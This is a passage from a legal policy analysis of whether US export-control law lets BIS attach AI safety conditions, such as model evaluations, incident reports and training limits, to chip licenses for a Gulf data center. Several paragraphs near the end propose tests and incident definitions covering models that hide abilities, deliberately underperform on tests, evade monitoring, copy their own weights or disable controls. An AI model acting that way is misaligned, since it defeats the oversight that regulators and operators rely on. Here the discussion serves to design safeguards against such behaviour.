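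The broad reading would allow license conditions that have nothing to do with the chips. Suppose the Gulf operator's parent company also builds hotels, and BIS makes the chip license depend on how the company treats its construction workers. Protecting human rights is one of the purposes in section 4811, so the broad reading would allow the condition. Few judges would believe that Congress meant BIS to use chip licenses to regulate hotel construction. The condition has to be connected to the chips in some way, and if BIS concedes this, it gives up the broad reading in its pure form.

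Some advocates of new chip conditions treat the legal question as settled. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that ECRA authorizes BIS to set conditions for access to licenses. He wants BIS to let companies ship more chips if the chips have built-in security features, including features that would make them less useful for training dual-use AI models. As a precedent, he cites the "encryption carve-out" of 2016, in which BIS exempted sensitive data from the normal restrictions if the exporter encrypted it to a strict standard. This is a good example of BIS relaxing a control to reward safer technology. But encryption and Burga's security features are both properties of what the exporter sends, so the narrow reading would allow both, and they offer little support for a duty to test someone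 else's AI model.

The narrow reading still leaves BIS room to regulate how chips are used, because the statute itself covers end uses. Paragraph (2) of section 4813(a) has the Secretary list end uses that threaten the United States, paragraph (4) restricts exports for those uses, and section 4814 has agencies approve policies for "end-use monitoring". Training a model is a use of a chip, so a limit on training runs satisfies the narrow reading if it also serves a purpose in section 4811. A requirement to report what a tenant did with the chips probably satisfies it too, especially since paragraph (8) of section 4813(a) supports such a requirement.

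The evaluation duty fits least well. If a developer trained a model in Riyadh and deployed it from a data center in Frankfurt, a duty to evaluate the model before deployment would concern a product of the chips and its use elsewhere. BIS could argue that nobody can tell whether the chips are contributing to a weapons program without testing the models trained on them. That argument is reasonable for tests of weapons-related abilities, but it gets weaker as the tests move further from the harms in section 4811(2)(A).

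### Whether section 4812(a) limits conditions on conduct

The best textual argument for restricting BIS comes from section 4812(a), where Congress gave the President two powers. Paragraph (1) covers the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, by Americans or foreigners. Paragraph (2) covers activities, but only those of US persons, and only if they relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, certain chemical plants, foreign maritime nuclear projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added "security" to this list in 2022, but the list does not include training a large AI model.

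If one of the Gulf operator's tenants were an American AI company, BIS could not use paragraph (2) to order a general evaluation of the company's models, because the order would regulate an activity outside the listed subjects. If BIS could put the same order in the operator's chip license, it would gain a power that Congress withheld. The argument is stronger for a Saudi or French tenant, because paragraph (2) does not cover foreign persons' activities at all.

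BIS has a good answer because the two paragraphs cover different situations. Congress needed paragraph (2) for cases in which no controlled item moves, such as when an American engineer flies abroad to repair a foreign missile with local parts. When an American chip does move, paragraph (1) applies, and control over an item has always included some control over its use. Section 4813(a)(5)(A) also supports this reading because it expressly allows conditions on foreign persons. If those conditions could deal only with the activities in section 4812(a)(2), the provision would cover little beyond resale and diversion.

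*Changji Esquel* helps BIS here, at least in tone. Changji argued that by listing some purposes Congress had excluded others, and the court was not persuaded. One could similarly argue that by listing some activities in section 4812(a)(2) Congress excluded others. That argument is better than Changji's because section 4812 is where Congress granted the authority, and BIS can't use the residual power in paragraph (16) to carry out an authority that the act doesn't contain.

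Section 4812(a) probably does not prevent BIS from setting conditions on the use of licensed chips, but it counts against conditions that regulate a developer as such. A drafter can check a proposed condition by asking whether the duty would still apply if the tenant moved its work from the licensed chips to other computers. If it would, BIS is regulating an activity rather than the use of an item, and will have a much harder time defending the condition.

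### Supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s

BIS can also cite its past practice. Courts don't have to accept that as proof of the agency's powers, but a long history that Congress knew about would make a use condition look less novel. The table compares the main examples.

| Export | What the US government required | Of whom | Did it govern use as well as access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray supercomputer for India, 1987 | Civilian work only, with safeguards against weapons research | Indian government and operator | Yes |
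| High-performance computers, 1990s | Approved uses only, supervision, checks on programs and logs | Foreign operator, guided by the exporter | Yes |
| H200-class chips for China, 2026 | Chip testing, a volume cap, customer screening, limits on transferring model weights | Exporter, and the recipient through the exporter | Partly: military and weapons uses, and where trained models may go |
| Chips for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Security and reporting requirements, with no public details | The two buyers | Unknown |

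The closest precedent for a safety condition is the Reagan administration's 1987 agreement to let India buy a Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer. India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but American officials worried that such machines could help other countries design nuclear weapons and missiles or break codes. The Cray was less powerful than the machine India had asked for, and the administration agreed to the sale on the understanding that India would use it for civilian work such as weather research and accept safeguards against other uses. The officials were worried about what Indian scientists might calculate on the computer, not that India would resell it.

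By the late 1990s, the Commerce Department had listed such safeguards as options in a supplement to Part 742 of the EAR. It could limit the foreign operator's use of the computer to activities that the license approved. It could also require the operator to post security staff at the site and the exporter to provide people to guide them. The staff would supervise the computer around the clock, decide who could use it and check the usage logs every day. If necessary, they could inspect a program before it ran, stop it mid-run and examine its output. They would also have to report security breaches, and the operator would have to cooperate with American inspections.

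These terms were more intrusive than anything in the Gulf case. Stopping a program to see whether a weather model is really a bomb simulation intrudes more than asking for a test report on a language model. The terms were also license conditions on a foreign operator, with duties to monitor and report, and a safety condition would take the same legal form.

Congress knew about this kind of oversight and added to it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which required the Commerce Department to check on many high-performance computers after delivery to countries of concern. When Congress gave BIS the power to impose "conditions" in 2018, the word already had this history in export control, so BIS can fairly argue that Congress did not mean to narrow its meaning.

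The precedent has limits, though. The Commerce Department imposed these safeguards under earlier legal authorities, and they seem never to have faced a serious test in court. They also served a traditional security aim, keeping the machine out of weapons work, and did not require India to make its weather forecasting safe. And a weather center ran a fairly small set of known programs, while a cloud data center may have thousands of customers whose code the operator is not supposed to read. The precedent supports conditions on what a foreign buyer computes, but not the idea that AI safety is itself a proper reason for them.

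A less famous case involves the exporter, a Houston company called Western Geophysical. It had three licenses to send underwater mapping equipment to China, where it would lease the equipment to a Chinese oil company's geophysical arm. The licenses had several conditions meant to keep the equipment under constant supervision. In 2000 the company was accused of violating the EAR 156 times by not following them, according to Mondaq's *Failure to Follow License Provisos*. The conditions guarded against diversion, so we can learn little from the case about conditions on use. But it shows that an American exporter can get into serious trouble over conditions that must be carried out abroad, and Nvidia or a server company would keep this in mind if BIS asked it to pass safety duties on to a Gulf data center.

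### H200-class chips for China

The most detailed recent example is the January 2026 rule for China and Macau. It covers chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Before the rule, BIS presumed that it would deny applications to export these chips there. An exporter that makes a series of certifications can now get a case-by-case review instead. (President Trump had announced the policy in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government, as JD Supra reported.)

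Most of these terms are formally certifications that an applicant makes to get a more favorable review. They act much like conditions because BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants a license. Under Part 750, a false or misleading statement voids the license from the day it was issued.

Several terms apply to the exporter alone. It must show that it is within the volume cap and that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' technical specifications, which it can do by testing a sample. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. BIS said in a press release that the testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", but the rule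 requires only confirmation of their technical capabilities and functions. Although the laboratory tests chips rather than AI models, BIS has now made a license depend on a private tester's findings, and a drafter of AI safety conditions could apply the same independence rules to model evaluators.

Other terms apply to the Chinese recipient through the exporter. The recipient has to describe its physical security and its procedures for screening customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The terms also prohibit military, nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons uses. This prohibition governs how someone uses the chips, but it covers only uses that the EAR already treat as dangerous.

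The term that goes furthest applies when the recipient rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that the recipient or its cloud customers "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to end users that the license does not disclose, or without BIS's permission. The recipient and its customers also may not give barred military or weapons-related parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS is thus controlling what happens to models after they are trained on the chips, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the narrow reading. This also helps BIS defend an evaluation duty, because if it may control where a model goes after training, it can argue that it may ask what the model can do before it is transferred.

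A challenger would answer that the weights term is still about access, because BIS wants to know who gets the model, not whether it is safe. BIS also cited section 4812 and paragraphs (1) to (16) of section 4813(a) as a group, without saying which of them covered model weights. That citation shows that BIS believes it has the power, but gives a court no reasoning to adopt.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 suggests that BIS is becoming more willing to consider how chips are used. BIS said it wanted to stop anyone from using American-based computing power abroad against US security or foreign policy. The rule requires a license for chips that will supply more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from Macau, China, or other D:5 countries. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if a data center starts supplying that much to such companies after it already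 has the chips. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online stores and social media companies, because it does not see the same threat in them. This exemption depends on use, so a data center has to know what its Chinese customers are computing to apply it, although the customer's identity still triggers the control.

### The 2025 approvals for Gulf buyers

The public knows least about the approvals most like the hypothetical case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a much newer and more powerful design than the H100. It said the approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee, but it did not publish those requirements.

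Microsoft, which runs its own data centers in the UAE, disclosed a little more about its licenses. It said it received them in September 2025 for chips equal in power to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, and that the approval was based on updated and stringent technology safeguards. Microsoft uses its chips in the country to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so its tenants and customers resemble those in the Gulf case. But "technology safeguards" most naturally means protection against theft and diversion, and Microsoft didn't describe any duty to evaluate models or limit training.

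On the public record, the Gulf approvals are precedent for imposing security and reporting conditions on a foreign recipient, but not necessarily for requiring reports about AI incidents. The required reports could cover chip inventories, customer lists, attempted thefts, or all of these. ECRA generally keeps information from license applications confidential, so the full terms may not become public for years. BIS's lawyers can read them, and should do so before drafting a safety condition for the next Gulf operator. If any of the 2025 licenses already requires model testing, it is a closer precedent than the Cray sale.

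## Conditions under the Validated End User program for data centers

An ordinary license covers particular shipments, so BIS would have to write safety conditions into every new license that the Gulf operator's suppliers needed. The Validated End User (VEU) program gives vetted buyers a standing authorization, so BIS can set the conditions once. BIS created the program for China in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) and later added India. In October 2024, BIS created the Data Center VEU for operators in other countries and renamed the original program the General VEU.

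The rules for both versions of the program are in 15 CFR 748.15. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the data center version in January 2025, but BIS has since rescinded that rule, so a drafter should start with the October 2024 terms.

### What an applicant has to disclose

The October 2024 text in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* allows exporters, reexporters and end users to apply. The Gulf operator could apply in its own name, whereas the applicant for an ordinary license is normally the American exporter. The data center must be in a country where advanced chips need a license, such as Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, but not in Country Group D:5, which includes China.

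The application is a request for an advisory opinion, with a list of the items the operator wants to receive. BIS also asks a data center for information that it doesn't ask of General VEU applicants:

- its current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevent it from naming them
- its business and corporate ties to parties on US restricted lists, such as the Entity List
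- the physical and digital security at each site, and the rules for employees' access
- an information security plan
- its network design, its service providers and the risks in its supply chain
- its export control training and compliance procedures

The information security plan is the condition closest to AI safety. The operator must include in it a technology control plan that lists the computing power each end use requires, and must explain how it logs and monitors activity, manages tenants' identities and access, and identifies, investigates and reports incidents. BIS had cybersecurity in mind, and it also asks there about compliance with the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Even so, before receiving any chips, an operator that answers all this has told BIS who its tenants are and roughly what they will use the computing power for.

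In its explanation of the October 2024 rule, BIS said reviewers would also consider whether the host country had given the United States assurances about "the safe and secure use of the technology". The country's government has to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give them, so a data center in Riyadh would need assurances from Saudi Arabia.

BIS didn't write this requirement into § 748.15 itself. Paragraph (a)(3) mentions only the host country's export controls and its support for the multilateral control regimes. The published criteria are expressly not exhaustive, so an operator's objection that they omit assurances would be weak. The wording also lets BIS ask governments for different assurances without amending the rule.

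### How the committee decides

The End-User Review Committee rules on applications. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy Departments are members. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company but can remove one by majority vote, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

The unanimity rule lets any department on the End-User Review Committee block an approval over a safety condition. With an ordinary license, the chair of the Operating Committee can decide against a department that wants a condition, and a majority can reject its appeal. On the End-User Review Committee, one department could refuse to approve an operator without model evaluations while another refused to approve it if they were required. The operator would then get no VEU status and would go back to ordinary licenses.

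The factors the committee considers under paragraph (a)(3) include the applicant's record of appropriate use, its compliance with export controls, its technology roadmap, its relationships with other companies and its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee also considers the applicant's ability to guard against "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". The word "misuse" is helpful to a drafter because it would cover a tenant that designed a pathogen on rented chips, even though no chip had left the building. The word is harder to apply to a careful developer that lost control of a model by accident.

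If the committee approves, BIS sends the operator a letter that lists the permitted items and any conditions. BIS said it would tailor the conditions to "the national security and foreign policy risks presented" and gave some examples. The operator might have to:

- meet physical and digital security requirements
- deny access to anyone working for entities or countries of concern, or for a party on the Entity List
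- let US officials inspect the site as necessary to check that it is meeting its conditions
- not provide computing power above set thresholds to entities or countries of concern

These are all security conditions, but they are only examples, and BIS gave a broader reason for the program. It warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current administration has given a similar reason for its own controls. Its November 2026 rule refers to the use of advanced models to develop more effective weapons of mass destruction and to carry out targeted cyber-disruption. A drafter can quote both passages to connect the chips, through the models trained on them, to the purposes in section 4811(2)(A).

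### What the operator certifies and reports

Before the first shipment, the exporter must get a written certification from the operator about its end use of the chips and its compliance with the program. Supplement No. 8 to Part 748 lists what the certification must contain, including consent to on-site reviews by US officials.

The operator may not use the chips for any activity described in Part 744 of the EAR, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Since November 2026, Part 744 has also contained the control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries. Read literally, the ban now stops a validated operator from using its VEU chips for that business. The operator would need an ordinary license, and BIS reviews those applications case by case.

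The operator has to keep the chips in its own approved facilities. It can move them to another site in the country only if that site is also approved for that operator, and it needs specific permission to send them abroad. It can rent out computing power, since BIS asks about its customers.

Twice a year, the operator must report its inventory of chips, when they arrived and who received them. It must also list its current customers and describe how it and each customer are using its computing power. BIS could already learn from these reports that a customer is training a large language model, though probably not what the model can do.

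BIS may ask to review the operator's records, including on site. Under paragraph (f), on-site reviews cover the certifications and the information in the twice-yearly reports, so they would not automatically extend to a tenant's test results. The sample condition on inspections is wider, covering whatever BIS needs to check whether the operator is meeting its conditions. If BIS included both that condition and an evaluation duty in the letter, its inspectors could ask to see the test results.

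BIS also treats the information in the application as "continuing representations of existing facts or circumstances", and the operator must promptly report any material change. If an operator stated in its application that it does not let tenants deploy large models without testing them, and dropped this policy a year later, it would have to tell BIS. But the clause only requires the operator to keep BIS informed, so a drafter who wants a duty to continue testing should put it in the letter.

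### How an authorization changes or ends

The government may revise, suspend or revoke an authorization, in whole or in part. Section 748.15 doesn't list any grounds for this, so an operator can lose its status without having broken a rule.

BIS has used this power against large companies. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung China Semiconductor and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary from the list. A company that loses its status keeps the items it already has and can still get more under ordinary licenses, so the threat of removal is strongest against an operator that plans to keep buying.

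Conditions attached to particular items also lapse once those items no longer need a license, as they do under an ordinary license. BIS clarified this for VEUs in *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012).

The 2012 rule also made suppliers notify a VEU in writing about what they ship to it under the program. These notices could matter a lot for a safety condition, because a data center may hold both chips received under its VEU status and chips bought under earlier licenses. The notices show which chips came with conditions. Without clear records, an operator could claim that a tenant trained a forbidden model on chips that the condition did not cover.

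### The universal and national versions of 2025

BIS replaced the Data Center VEU on paper little more than three months after the program began, when the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split it into a Universal VEU and a National VEU.

Only companies with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 close allies and partners could become Universal VEUs. With one approval, such a company could build data centers in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its advanced computing power in the United States and those 18 countries, and it could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its advanced computing power in the United States.

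The National VEU was open to companies from other countries, except Macau and any country under a US arms embargo. Each authorization covered one country, and BIS capped the computing power each company could install there. The cap was to rise in stages to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. A Saudi company could have applied only for this version.

Both versions came with stricter security standards. Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding standard for cloud services that hold unclassified data, along with further rules on physical security, staff and supply chains. BIS also wanted data centers to protect the weights of advanced models, which the same rule brought under export control. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that the baseline security obligations would apply from January 15, 2026.

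The Universal VEU is the more interesting precedent for safety conditions. To stay within its percentage limits, an American company would have had to count the chips in its data centers in Texas and Virginia, even though it had never exported them. BIS was thus prepared to use an export authorization to influence how a company arranged its business worldwide, which goes well beyond the narrow reading that licensing conditions must be tied to the exported item. But the precedent is weak because no company ever had to comply. The Commerce Department gave up on the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before the general compliance date, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

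### What is in force now

The November 2026 rule carried out the rescission. BIS said it was rescinding the worldwide license requirement and "other regulatory changes implemented by the AI Diffusion rule", and it listed Part 748 among the parts being amended. By this description, the universal and national versions are gone and the October 2024 terms apply again.

The current text of § 748.15 is somewhat uncertain. Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, though neither of the two parts it names as kept concerns the VEU program. BIS's online copy of § 748.15 has the October 2024 wording and is labeled current, but it was last updated on November 1, 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule existed, so it can't show whether the section has changed since. A drafter should check the November rule's amendments to § 748.15 and its supplements before relying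 on any one paragraph.

BIS seems never to have approved a data center under the program. An approval would be public, because suppliers may ship only to the companies named in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748. When BIS republished that list in October 2024, it contained General VEUs in China, such as subsidiaries of the chip companies AMD and Applied Materials. BIS expected only ten applications as a result of the new rule. The large Gulf projects have since taken other routes, such as Microsoft's licenses, the separate approvals for G42 and Humain, and the July 2026 list for the UAE. The current Supplement No. 7 is still worth checking, but a drafter will probably find no earlier approval letter to use as a model.

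### Whether the program suits safety conditions

The first argument for using the program is that the operator consents to its conditions. The operator applies for VEU status to get easier access to chips, and it can decline if it dislikes the terms. It agrees in writing to inspections, which matters because US officials otherwise have no general right to enter a data center in Riyadh. Its duties also continue between shipments. However, consent doesn't give BIS any new powers, because a condition on a VEU authorization rests on the same paragraph of section 4813(a) as a condition on a license.

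The government assurances may be the program's biggest advantage. Matching commitments by the United States and the buyer's government would help bring a safety condition under subparagraph (E) of section 4811(2). With an ordinary license, BIS might have to start talks on those commitments from scratch. Under the VEU program, the buyer's government has to come to the Commerce and State Departments anyway, and the departments already want to discuss safe use of the chips. They could ask that government to require evaluations of powerful models under its own law. Such a promise could also outlast the license requirement, unlike the conditions in the operator's letter.

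BIS wrote almost every term of the program to prevent diversion, theft or use by a barred party. A challenger would argue that "misuse" and "safe" must be read with that purpose in mind. That argument is reasonable, but BIS can change the wording. An amendment needn't take long, because section 4821(a) of Title 50 allows BIS to issue rules without advance notice or public comment, as it did with the October 2024 rule.

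The more practical difficulty is that operators can buy chips without the program. Under Section 748.15, an unsuccessful request creates no new license requirement and doesn't make the company ineligible for licenses. If the committee insisted on safety conditions, the Gulf operator could withdraw its request and have its supplier apply for an ordinary license instead. It would lose little, since one license could cover the whole order of 20,000 chips. VEU status is worth more to an operator that expects to buy from several suppliers every year.

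BIS could put the same conditions in ordinary licenses, which would remove the incentive to avoid the program. It could also make VEU status more attractive, for example by promising faster decisions or larger quantities to operators that accept evaluations. At least one of these steps would probably be necessary, because the program seems to have attracted no data centers on its present terms and won't attract many if BIS adds duties without offering anything in return.

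### Where the three conditions would fit

BIS could try to put any of the three Gulf conditions in an approval letter, because § 748.15 doesn't limit the subject of a condition. The existing clauses support some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Existing clauses that help | What the letter would have to add | When BIS should amend the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate models before deployment | Guarding against misuse; ban on weapons uses; inspections | Which models, which tests and who performs them | To make evaluations a standard term for all data centers |
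| Report serious incidents | Incident plan; prompt notice of material changes; twice-yearly reports | A definition that covers AI incidents, and a short deadline | To create a standard form and deadline |
| No training run above 10^26 FLOP without approval | Computing power stated by end use; thresholds for parties of concern | A limit for all tenants, and a procedure for approving runs | Before imposing it on anyone |

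Incident reporting needs the fewest changes. The operator already has to submit a plan for reporting incidents, so BIS could use the letter to define incidents to include, for example, a tenant's model helping someone attack a power grid. The letter should also set a reporting deadline in days, because the twice-yearly reports are too slow. The report on the second half of the year is due on January 15, so BIS might not hear about a July 1 incident for six and a half months. A duty in a single operator's letter would probably not need a control number under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more persons.

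The existing clauses would support a duty to evaluate models if BIS keeps it close to the ban on weapons uses. The letter could require tests of whether large models trained in the data center can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and BIS could explain that it needs the results to judge whether the operator is guarding against misuse. The clauses give much less support to tests for unreliable advice or biased answers. If BIS wanted the same tests from every operator, it should add an evaluation plan to the required contents of an application and the results to the twice-yearly reports. Its right to review records would then cover the results.

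The training limit fits the VEU program least well. BIS's sample condition on computing power applies only to entities and countries of concern, and the Gulf operator has no tenants from China or another D:5 country, so the condition might never affect a training run there. The operator's reports could also come too late. A run of 10^26 FLOP on all 20,000 chips would take a little under five months, so a tenant could start one in January and finish before the next report was due in July. BIS would need a new rule requiring notice before a run begins, and officials to decide whether each run may go ahead, but the VEU program exists to spare trusted buyers that kind of case-by-case permission.

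## Requiring safety evaluations and incident reports

The evaluation duty and the incident reports in the Gulf case would both give BIS information about AI models. An incident report passes on something the operator or its tenant already knows, but an evaluation duty makes someone run tests they might not otherwise have run. Requiring tests is harder to justify legally than requiring reports. It is also harder to arrange, because the operator doesn't have the models.

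### Three ways to word an evaluation duty

One workable option is to apply the duty to any general-purpose model that a tenant trains with more than 10^25 FLOP on the licensed chips. With the chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, reaching that threshold would take the whole data center about two weeks and a tenant with 2,000 chips nearly five months. The bank's model for sorting complaints would be exempt. Counting only the licensed chips ties the duty to the export, but it would let a tenant stay under the threshold by splitting its training between two sites.

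The condition should also require the tenant to report results without needing BIS to approve them before it releases its model. Requiring approval would look like the mandatory preclearance that Executive Order 14409 expressly does not authorize.

**Weapons and cyberattacks.** The narrowest duty covers only harms that Congress listed in section 4811(2)(A):

> Before deploying a covered model or moving its weights out of the data center, whichever comes first, the developer must test whether the model can substantially help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer must send BIS a summary of its methods and results.

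A challenger's best objection is that a model that has only been tested has not contributed to any weapon, even if the test shows that it could. BIS can answer this better if it states in the condition that it will use the results to set the level of security for the data center that holds the model. A model that can help design a pathogen is worth stealing, so its data center needs stronger security than one that holds an ordinary chatbot. An evaluation used this way supports a security condition, and preventing theft is the aim with the strongest basis in the statute.

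Requiring tests before the weights are moved covers a tenant that trains a model in Riyadh and deploys it from Frankfurt. If the duty applied only before deployment, the tenant could copy the model to Germany, end its rental contract and never run the tests. Under this wording, it must test while it is still using the chips. But developers often continue training a model after moving it, so the version they release may be more capable than the one they tested.

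A broader duty would require developers to test whether a model hides its abilities, evades monitoring or tries to escape human control. The statutory basis for this duty is weak, as it is for any condition aimed at loss of control. It would also be hard to apply, because researchers have no settled test for deception, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Developers wouldn't know how to comply, and BIS couldn't easily tell whether a developer had broken the rule or had tested in good faith and missed something.

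BIS can reduce both problems by asking about specific acts, not about deception as such:

> The tests must cover whether the model can, without a person telling it to, break into other computers, copy its own weights or disable the data center's monitoring.

A model that copied its weights out of the data center would cause the same loss as a theft, so BIS could defend this sentence on the same grounds as a rule against theft. The narrower wording does not cover deliberate underperformance. A model would pass the weapons tests if it deliberately did badly on them, and the tests might not reveal this. BIS could ask the developer to describe any checks it made for such behavior, without requiring a particular result.

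Several large AI developers publish a safety framework, which explains which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if they find any. BIS could require every large tenant to adopt and follow one. BIS would then not have to design tests itself, and the requirement could change as the science improved. But the only likely legal basis is foreign policy, preferably with a memorandum between the United States and the buyer's government to bring the requirement under section 4811(2)(E).

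The framework duty is also the most vulnerable to the argument that BIS is regulating a developer and not the use of an item. A company's framework applies to all its models, wherever it trains them, so a duty to follow it would continue if the tenant moved its work to other computers. And the company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, which would let it change its own license terms. A narrower version would avoid most of this:

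The developer must give BIS the safety policy that applies to the covered model. While it uses the licensed chips, the developer must follow the parts of that policy on weapons, cyberattacks and theft of model weights, and must notify BIS 30 days before weakening them.

With these limits, the framework duty adds little to the weapons and cyber tests. A drafter should probably use those tests, add the sentence about what a model can do without instructions, and let a tenant comply by following its own framework if that framework requires equivalent tests.

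It is also worth adding a fallback clause that requires developers to hand over the results of relevant tests they have already run. If a court held that BIS could not order new tests, this clause could still be valid under BIS's power to demand information, although an American tenant might object that it compels speech. The clause would produce results only from companies that test their models anyway.

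### Passing the duty on to tenants

The operator can measure how many chips a tenant uses and for how long, but it normally can't see the tenant's model, and most tenants would not want it to. The tenant can test the model but doesn't hold the license. BIS can extend safety duties to the tenant through a flow-down clause, which requires one party to a contract to put the same duty into its contracts with others. The US Defense Department uses such a clause to make its contractors require cyber incident reports from subcontractors that handle sensitive information. A subcontractor reports directly to the department and gives the contractor only the report number.

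For the Gulf data center, a flow-down clause could work like this:

1. BIS directs a condition at the operator. The operator may not let any tenant use more than 1,000 of the licensed chips at once unless the tenant's contract contains BIS's terms.
2. In the contract, the tenant promises to tell the operator when it expects a model to pass 10^25 FLOP, to run the tests and to send the results to BIS.
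3. BIS sends the tenant a receipt, and the tenant gives the receipt number to the operator. If the number doesn't arrive on time, the operator must suspend the tenant's access to the licensed chips.
4. A tenant that rents its share to another developer must put the same terms in that contract.

The receipt matters because the operator may be the tenant's competitor. G42, for example, is an AI company as well as a buyer of chips, and an American developer would not want to show G42 a list of its own model's weaknesses. A full test report might also contain technical details about pathogens or computer exploits that are themselves subject to export controls, so the tenant might also need a license to send the report to a Saudi operator.

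The condition should set out the operator's responsibilities precisely. The operator should be liable if it left out the terms, ignored a missing receipt or overlooked usage records that plainly showed a large training run. It should not be liable if a tenant lied to BIS about a test the operator never saw, since few operators would accept a license that made them guarantee their customers' test results.

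An American tenant might object that BIS is using a foreign chip owner to regulate an American company. BIS could reply that the tenant chose to rent chips that came with conditions, and that the tenant can train the same model in the United States without those conditions. This reply works only if the duty applies only to the licensed chips, so the contract terms must not mention the tenant's other models. BIS could also accept proof that the tenant had given the government access to the model under Executive Order 14409. This should be one of several ways to comply, because the order makes that access voluntary.

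A French tenant may already have to do much of this evaluation and reporting, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market to evaluate them and report serious incidents. BIS could accept documents prepared for the Act where they cover the same abilities.

Timing is a problem for any flow-down clause. A tenant that signed its contract before BIS issued the license has no duty to accept new terms, and a large tenant may refuse. BIS should therefore require the operator to get each tenant to accept the terms before the tenant first uses the licensed chips, when the operator can still withhold the chips.

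### Which incidents to report

A duty to report "serious incidents" would combine events that have little in common.

| Incident | Who usually learns of it first | Closest existing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or diverts chips | Operator | Inventory reports and on-site reviews under the VEU program |
| Someone breaks into the data center's systems | Operator | Incident plan in a Data Center VEU application |
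| Someone steals a model's weights | Operator or tenant | The same incident plan; for China, limits on transferring weights |
| A model does serious harm | Tenant, user or victim | None in the EAR |

BIS already asks Data Center VEU applicants about diversion, intrusion and theft. In the version of *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* available in June 2026, it even asks some applicants how they could show that chips had not left the country, for instance by measuring how long signals take to reach nearby secure servers. BIS could therefore use the Gulf license to require reports of the three security incidents with little legal risk. The supplement contains no questions about how tenants' models behave.

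Harmful model behavior needs its own clause, so that a court could strike it down without affecting the rest. A challenger could object that Congress listed deliberate acts in section 4811(2)(A), while many AI incidents are accidents. BIS can answer this objection better for reports than for tests. When a model breaks into a power company's network, nobody may know at first whether a person directed it. BIS needs the report to find out, so it can't limit the reporting duty to deliberate attacks.

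BIS could define these events as follows:

> A model incident is an event, outside a test, in which a covered model, with or without instructions from a person:
>
> (a) substantially helped someone trying to make or use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon;
>
> (b) broke into or disrupted a computer system that critical infrastructure depends on; or
>
> (c) copied its own weights to another computer without permission, or disabled controls meant to monitor or stop it.

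Paragraph (a) would not cover a student who asked a model about anthrax for an exam. Paragraph (b) leaves out an attack on an online shop, which may be a serious crime but is harder to connect to the statute. Paragraph (c) has the weakest legal basis, although its first half covers something close to the theft of model weights. None of the three covers bad financial advice or biased or rude answers.

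The definition also leaves out failed attempts, which is a drawback because a report that a model had tried and failed to enter a hospital's network would give BIS an early warning. But developers may see many minor attempts, and BIS could end up with hundreds of reports it has no use for. A reasonable compromise would be to add attempts under (b) that got past at least one security barrier.

### A deadline and a recipient

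The Defense Department gives its contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident after discovering it, and the same period would suit both kinds of incident here:

> The developer must notify BIS within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a model incident has occurred, and must send a full account within 30 days. The operator has the same duty if it learns of the incident first.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, because otherwise the deadline could pass before anyone told the developer what happened. The first notice can be short. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BIS could add a 24-hour deadline for such emergencies, but investigators often need a few days to learn whether a model was involved.

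The developer's duty should last for a fixed period after training, such as two years, even if the developer has left the data center. The rental contract would have to state that the duty continues after the rental ends. Otherwise, a developer could finish training, move the model elsewhere and owe no reports during the years when people use it.

BIS should receive the reports itself, since it can respond by changing the license. It could pass reports about infrastructure to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps American companies defend their networks. It could get technical advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department, which already works on testing AI models. Sending every report to all three from the start would create more work for the developer and leave it unclear which agency had to act.

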